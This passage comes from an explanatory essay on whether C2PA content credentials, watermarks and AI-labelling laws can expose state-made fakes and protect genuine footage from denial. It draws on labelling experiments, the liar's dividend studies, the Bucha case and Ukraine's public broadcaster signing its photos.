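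The *Post* and Indicator both tested items that AI companies had marked as AI-made. Platforms might treat a broadcaster's signed video differently, but a platform that deletes every credential on upload will delete the broadcaster's too. The platforms' promises also concern AI labels, so a fake that a state made with actors, or with its own generator that adds no marks, would go up unlabelled even if every platform kept its promise.

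People who look for credentials find very few. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) describes two weeks with a browser extension that displays the credentials of pictures on web pages. The reviewers found it mostly useless, and blamed the patchy adoption of C2PA, not the extension. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports an automated survey of online images, in which 15 of 6,845 (0.22%) had a manifest in July 2026, up from 0.09% in May.

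### Why credentials get lost, and how a watermark could restore them

Platforms convert most uploads into their own formats and sizes to save bandwidth. The converted file usually lacks the original's manifest. Copying the manifest over would not help, because the converted file would not match the hash in it.

To preserve the record properly, a platform would have to add a second manifest under its own signature to every signed upload, as the newspaper's editing software did with the bridge photo. Platforms also have an innocent reason to delete hidden data, since many people don't realise that a photo can contain their location.

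Some platforms read the credential before discarding it. Adobe's Andy Parsons, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it. Make Influence, a marketing company, says that most major platforms use the metadata to apply their own label and then remove the metadata. The label stays on that platform, so if someone downloads the clip and reposts it elsewhere, the copy has no provenance data. Make Influence also reports that the US think tank RAND, in a June 2026 analysis, considered it unrealistic to expect the standard to be followed at every step between camera and screen.

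When a platform compresses an image, it deletes the embedded manifest but leaves the picture looking much the same. Watermarks that link to a copy of the manifest in an online store are meant to repair this loss, since a decoder can often still read the watermark and fetch the copy.

The repair has its own weaknesses. The recovered manifest contains the hash of the original video, which a compressed copy won't match, so only the watermark links the copy to the manifest. Somebody has to run the manifest stores too, and Young and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out good practice for them, including whether to centralize them. They also warn that attackers can learn from a public watermark detector's results, and advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making a detector public.

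New laws are pushing AI companies to offer public detectors. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies with large numbers of users and found none at seven. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool. TikTok's detector reads both manifests and watermarks, but the company admits it can miss TikTok's own AI content when someone has stripped the metadata or the watermark has degraded, according to EBU Spotlight. For now, watermarks are an unreliable way to recover a lost record. They also don't help with a state's own fake, which has no record to recover.

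### How viewers respond

Even an intact credential is useful only if it changes what people believe. In an early experiment, Kevin Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the US and UK pictures and videos with provenance information (*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, 2023). The information often lowered people's trust in deceptive items, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images.

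The experimenters also found that incomplete and invalid provenance records changed people's judgements, in some cases leading them to disbelieve honest media. This is a serious problem because genuine files do fail validation. The Arizona election image failed within a year, and Nikon's revocation invalidated honest photographers' credentials. Some of the experimenters worked at Adobe, which had reason to hope for a better result, so the finding deserves some weight.

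The experiment provides less evidence about how people respond to a missing credential, because its participants could see a notice that something was wrong with the record. An unsigned picture in a social media feed has no such notice, so viewers have to realize on their own that the credential is missing.

Later work has mostly tested AI labels. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Arosha Bandara, Dilrukshi Gamage and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. The labels made people significantly more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but did not significantly change whether they said they would like, comment on or share it. Labels may therefore correct people's beliefs about a fake without slowing its spread, which would do little to deter a state that only wants to spread confusion.

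People also overlook subtle signs. PPC Land (2026) reports that when the EU tested its new icons for AI content on users in several countries, versions with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear than an icon alone. If viewers can overlook an icon, they are even less likely to notice that one is missing.

Labels on some items can also make the others more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines with 5,271 people. People who saw warnings on some of the false headlines rated the other false headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment with 1,568 people, the warnings had the same effect on decisions about sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

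The experiment tested fact-checks, so its results may not fully apply to AI labels, but a simple calculation points to the same conclusion. It uses the earlier mix of 300 synthetic and 700 genuine recordings. It assumes that platforms label synthetic recordings at the rates Indicator measured in March 2026 and never label a genuine one by mistake.

| Platform | Share of AI items labelled | Chance that an unlabelled recording is genuine |
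|---|---|---|
| No labelling at all | 0% | 70% |
| Instagram (images only) | 14% | 73% |
| TikTok | About a third | 78% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 82% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 88% |

A viewer on LinkedIn would be right to trust an unlabelled recording more than before, because the platform has labelled many of the fakes. But a state's fakes will also be unlabelled if it generates them without marks. Better labelling of commercial AI output would therefore make those fakes more credible.

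### What the marking laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Organisations and professionals who use the generators must visibly label deepfakes, along with AI-written text on matters of public interest that no responsible editor has reviewed. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that generators already on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking. That date was a late compromise after the Commission had proposed February 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The extension has now expired (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

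A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. For most content, it asks AI companies to add signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark, and to provide a detector that is normally free. Signatories must also make their watermark detection work across companies by 2 February 2027. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, but Indicator counts only 82 signatories to the part for AI providers.

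Article 50 does not bind platforms that only carry other people's content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks. Preservation, the weakest step in the *Post*'s test, therefore remains voluntary for these platforms in Europe.

California's AI Transparency Act does cover platforms. The state legislature moved the act's start date for AI companies to 2 August 2026 and added later duties for large platforms, sites that host AI generators for download, and makers of recording devices. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, make it available to users, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. LexBlog puts the threshold for a large platform at more than two million monthly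 users. From 2028, manufacturers of cameras and other recording devices must build provenance data into new models sold in the state. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* says the devices must embed the data by default and puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation.

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels to the content they generate and hidden marks to its metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and tell users what they find.

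| | AI companies | Platforms | Camera makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark output, since 2 August 2026 (older systems since 2 December) | No duty under Article 50 | No duty under Article 50 |
| California | Mark output and offer a detector, since 2 August 2026 | Detect and disclose provenance data, from 1 January 2027 | Include provenance data in new devices, from 1 January 2028 |
| China | Add visible and hidden marks, since 1 September 2025 | Check for marks and label content, since 1 September 2025 | No duty |

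None of the three requires platforms to warn people that a picture has no credential. China's rules come closest, because they require platforms to label a file as suspected AI if it has no hidden mark but they detect traces of AI generation in it. This would not flag a video of an actor, because the rule still depends on finding signs of AI.

The EU's AI Act covers some foreign operations in principle. The European Commission counts public authorities among the users who must label deepfakes, along with users outside the EU who post them on the open internet expecting Europeans to see them. A Russian contractor could fit that description. But the Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and an intelligence service might claim this exemption. Even if the Act did apply, an EU regulator would have little chance of collecting a fine from a foreign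 intelligence service.

The operators can also avoid the marking duty on AI companies. Article 50 doesn't require any marking from someone who publishes an open-source model without a finished system around it, and CopyCop already runs modified open models on its own servers. California will go further in January 2027, when sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer generators that lack the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). This could keep such tools from some casual users, but not from a government that already has a copy. China's rules apply to services for the public in China, so they don't obviously cover an in-house tool that a Chinese agency uses to address people abroad. No marking law applies when Storm-1516 simply films actors talking to a camera.

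The laws will probably have the most effect on people who use commercial generators and don't bother to remove the marks, including careless state contractors. In the EU, the prankster doesn't have to label the bridge picture, because the European Commission treats a private person's deepfakes on social media as personal use. The company whose generator made the picture must still mark it.

### How much belief an unsigned fake loses

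These findings help to estimate u, the chance in the cost model that people believe an unsigned fake. Let d be the fraction of belief that a fake loses, averaged over all its viewers, because it has no credential. Then

u = s(1 − d)

With the model's invented values, where s is 0.5 and a false signature costs $50,000, the state gains from buying a signature when d is above 2%. The prankster, who values an evening's work at $50, gives up only when d is above 80%.

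At present d is probably far below 2%. An ideal viewer would check every picture for a credential and start with a 50% belief that it is real. If 0.22% of genuine pictures have credentials, as in IPTC's survey, a missing credential lowers that belief to about 49.95%, which makes d roughly 0.1%. A false signature would then be worth about $2,700 to the state, less than the $10,000 assumed earlier for finding a flaw in a camera. Real viewers check far less often, and platforms delete credentials that viewers might have checked. For ordinary news pictures, u is therefore almost equal to s, and signing hinders neither the state nor the prankster.

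The new laws may not lower u soon, because the duty to mark AI output came first and camera makers have until 2028. In the meantime, most visible labels will mark content as AI-made, and if Pennycook and colleagues' result applies, people may believe unlabelled fakes slightly more. That would make d negative and give a state even less reason to pay for a signature.

Fakes that impersonate a broadcaster could be an exception. If a broadcaster signs nearly everything, and California's rules lead platforms to keep and display its credentials from January 2027, regular viewers could learn to expect them. Within a few years, viewers might be much less likely to believe a clip with a stolen BBC logo, but almost as likely as before to believe an unsigned video from a supposed witness.

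## Does signing protect genuine footage from being denied?

Governments also lie by denying real events. If the resident publishes the video of the rusted bridge cables, officials can say that someone made it with AI. Signing ought to help most in this situation, because there is no forger to catch and the person with the genuine footage wants other people to check it.

In 2019, law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a liar gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. As the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, explains their theory, false claims that real recordings are AI-made become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become. Warnings about deepfakes can therefore help people lie about real recordings, even if they have never made a deepfake.

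### Testing the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Two were Democrats, two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it. All five surveys presented the scandals as text, but two showed some participants a video instead.

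In four of the surveys, some participants then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. A control group saw no reply. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

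Two of the surveys, from 2021 and 2022, compared text with video directly. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists regard 0.2 as a medium-sized effect.

| Politician's reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty about what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
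| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

The lie worked well against text. In the 2021 survey, it cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. It mostly failed against video, so a credential on the video would have added little protection.

Video may now be easier to deny. Only one lie worked against video, and it did so in the later survey, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. That survey also took place just after an election, which may have made people more partisan. Schiff and colleagues point out that image and video generators have spread widely since then. If people trust video less on sight, a credential could add more.

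However, proving that a recording is genuine may not remove the whole liar's dividend. In most of the surveys, the politicians gained support without a significant fall in belief in the scandal. Only the last survey, which asked a clearer question, found such a fall, from 44% to about 35%. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back, whether or not the story was true. False claims of misinformation also had no statistically significant advantage over plain denials, so part of the dividend may be much older than AI.

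### Bucha

Russian troops withdrew from Bucha, a town near Kyiv, at the end of March 2022. Within days, photos and videos showed the bodies of civilians lying in its streets. On 3 April Russia's Defence Ministry called the footage a staged provocation. It argued that its troops had left on 30 March and that the pictures had appeared only afterwards.

Investigators answered with evidence from before the withdrawal. The *New York Times* compared a video from the beginning of April with satellite images from Maxar. The images showed that dark objects the size of human bodies had appeared on Yablunska Street between 9 and 11 March, exactly where the video showed bodies three weeks later. Drone footage from early March also showed a Russian armoured vehicle firing at a cyclist, and later footage showed a body beside a bicycle in the same place.

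Signatures on the April videos would have added little to this. The ministry's main claim was that Ukrainians had staged the scene, and a camera signs footage whether or not the scene is staged. A timestamp from April would only have confirmed a date that Russia already accepted.

A picture of the same bodies with a trusted timestamp from 15 March would have been far more valuable, because it would have shown that these people died while Russian troops held the town. But somebody would have had to take it on a street that Russian soldiers controlled. If their phone had no connection, they could not have obtained the timestamp until later, perhaps after the withdrawal, when it would have proved much less.

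### Other ways to deny a picture

Timestamps work less well when officials claim that a picture is old. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". To answer him, a photographer would have to prove that a picture was taken no earlier than the event. A C2PA timestamp proves only that the picture is no newer than the timestamp. The camera's own clock would support the photographer, if people trusted it, and Apple's signed time tokens would be stronger evidence because they limit how old a picture can be.

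Signing is most useful when someone claims that a computer made the picture. In 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that photos of the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) gives this as an example of deepfakes making news even when none existed. A signature from a well-protected camera would have been direct evidence against Trump's claim, although thousands of people who were at the rallies could also contradict it.

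Officials sometimes deny what a recording shows without calling it fake. Poynter (2026) reports that after Trump repeatedly confused Greenland with Iceland on video, the White House press secretary told a reporter that it had not happened. A credential can't help in such cases because the video's authenticity is not in dispute.

A signature helps more against a claim that footage is AI-made than against a claim that it was staged. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a neutral viewer who has heard the government's denial thinks the footage is 60% likely to be genuine, 30% likely to be AI-made and 10% likely to be staged. A signature that the viewer fully trusts rules out AI, which leaves odds of 60 to 10 that the footage is genuine, so the viewer's belief that it is genuine rises to 86%. If the viewer had instead put staging at 30% and AI at 10%, the same signature would raise that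 belief only to 67%.

A government can exploit this difference. When a video has a trusted credential, officials can claim that the people in it are actors instead of calling it AI-generated. That claim may be harder to believe, especially if they have already called the video AI-generated, but no signature can refute it. Investigators would need independent evidence from sources that could not have coordinated a lie, as they had for Bucha.

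### Ukraine's public broadcaster

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, announced a trial of signing its own photos in July 2026. It explained that AI can quickly produce realistic images and that manipulated material serves as wartime disinformation. It hopes that people will be able to tell its original work from synthetic content. Readers of its website can click a "cr" mark on a picture to see where it came from and how staff have edited it. Suspilne plans to add sound and video.

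The BBC's research department proposed the project, and the BBC's charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two professional cameras that support C2PA. SSL.com, a certificate authority, donated two kinds of certificate. One lets Suspilne sign the record of a picture's origin and edits. The other follows CAWG's identity rules and names Suspilne as the publisher, so readers don't have to infer the publisher from a camera maker's name.

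Suspilne sent Dmytro Khilchenko, its board member for production and technology, to the Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. IPTC, which helped run the meeting, lists the broadcaster's explanation of why it signs its journalism among the highlights. Kodera (2026), writing about the summit for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, argues that people once expected C2PA signatures to help them spot fakes, but that the practical task now is to sign what is real.

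The signature is useful evidence for a foreign editor deciding whether to believe Russia's claim that Suspilne's picture of a missile strike is AI-made. It shows that Suspilne vouches for the picture, and if one of the new cameras took it, the record goes back to the moment of capture. The editor still has to trust Suspilne not to stage a scene.

Two cameras can record only a small part of a war, though. Residents and soldiers film many attacks on their phones before a news crew arrives. Suspilne could sign such a video after checking it, but the signature would be evidence only of the newsroom's checks, not of the filming.

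Video is also harder to sign than photos. Kodera reports that Sony released the first C2PA camcorder in 2025 and has since added video signing to some of its other cameras, but notes that these cameras can't supply all news footage. Adobe Premiere supports the standard, but the specialised programs newsrooms use to edit reports do not. A signed video may therefore lose its provenance record in the newsroom, before it reaches any social media platform.

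### Evidence for investigators and courts

Investigators can protect footage that nobody signed at the start. Starling Lab, a research programme based partly at Stanford University, works on methods for this, and its *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) sets out how they fit together.

Suppose the resident's old phone doesn't support C2PA. An investigator who receives the video computes its hash and sends the hash to a timestamping service. The service collects many hashes from different people and combines them into one:

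R = hash(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

The service then records R somewhere public that nobody can quietly alter. Some services use a blockchain, and one printed its hashes in the *New York Times*. If anyone later changes the video, its hash will no longer lead to the published R. So the investigator can prove that this exact file existed by the date R was published, even to someone who doesn't trust the investigator.

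Starling Lab's tool, Authenticated Attributes, lets people add signed statements about a file. An investigator might state where a video was filmed, and a news agency might state that it considers the video genuine. Each signs its own statement, which identifies the video by its file hash, so a reader can check that the agency made that statement about that exact file.

This approach avoids some weaknesses of Content Credentials. It works with any phone, and the hash reveals nothing about the video, so the resident could register it months before it was safe to publish. A published hash also doesn't expire, unlike the credential on the Arizona election image, which failed validation within a year. That matters for war crimes, which may not come to trial for many years.

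However, the protection begins only when somebody records the hash. If the resident altered the video before handing it over, the record would preserve the altered version. The earlier someone registers a file, the harder it is for a government to claim that investigators tampered with it.

Human rights investigators have begun to test these techniques on evidence of war crimes, according to a Poynter article by a fellow at Starling Lab. Historians have also used them to secure the testimonies of 60,000 genocide survivors.

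Courts may need signatures less than the public does. Diamantis and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, consider the worst case, in which fakes are free to make and nobody can distinguish them from real recordings. They argue that courts would cope as they have long coped with lying witnesses and doctored photographs. Each side can challenge the other's evidence, and jurors can consider where a recording came from and whether it fits everything else they know. A signature or a registered hash would help, but the person who filmed the video could also testify and face questions.

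The three scholars expect society to adapt in a similar way, as people learn that they can't automatically trust digital media. This expectation seems too optimistic for wartime propaganda. A court can spend months on one recording, while most people who see a government's denial on social media will never hear the other side question it.

### Whose footage, and which audience

Most witnesses still can't sign what they film. Journalists can install a free app, ProofMode, to record provenance data, but someone who happens to see a bridge fall is unlikely to have it. Some who could sign will choose not to because the record might identify them.

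If signing became normal, officials could also cite the missing credential as a reason to doubt the resident's video, and their denial would sound more reasonable than it does today.

Officials can also attack the credentials themselves. After Adam Horshack's forgeries, anyone who wanted to dismiss a signed Nikon photo could cite a real case of forgery. A government can benefit from a signing system's flaws by waiting for a hobbyist or a security company to break the system publicly.

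Privacy protections also make it harder to show that footage came from several witnesses. Ten videos of the same event are strong evidence if they come from ten independent people. But if a phone protects its owner's privacy by using a new certificate for each file, as Google's Pixel 10 does for photos, viewers can't tell from the certificates whether two files came from the same phone. Investigators would have to speak to the witnesses or compare camera angles to establish that there was more than one.

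The hardest people to convince are those loyal to the government that denies the event. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, blaming opponents raised a politician's support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the same party and 0.17 among members of the other party. People who already want to believe a denial may not look for a credential. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) argues more generally that provenance can improve transparency but can't determine what people believe.

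Such an audience can also find reasons to reject the signature. Suspilne's certificates come from an American company, and CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026) reports that the UK Foreign Office supported the project. Neither fact casts doubt on the photos, but Russian state television could present both as proof of a Western operation. Russia could also keep foreign issuers off the trust lists that its own platforms use. It set up a national authority for website certificates in March 2022, after Western sanctions made foreign certificates harder to get.

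Better evidence from Bucha did not change the Russian government's account. On 12 April 2022, eight days after the *New York Times* published its comparison with the satellite images, Vladimir Putin called the reports of the killings fake.
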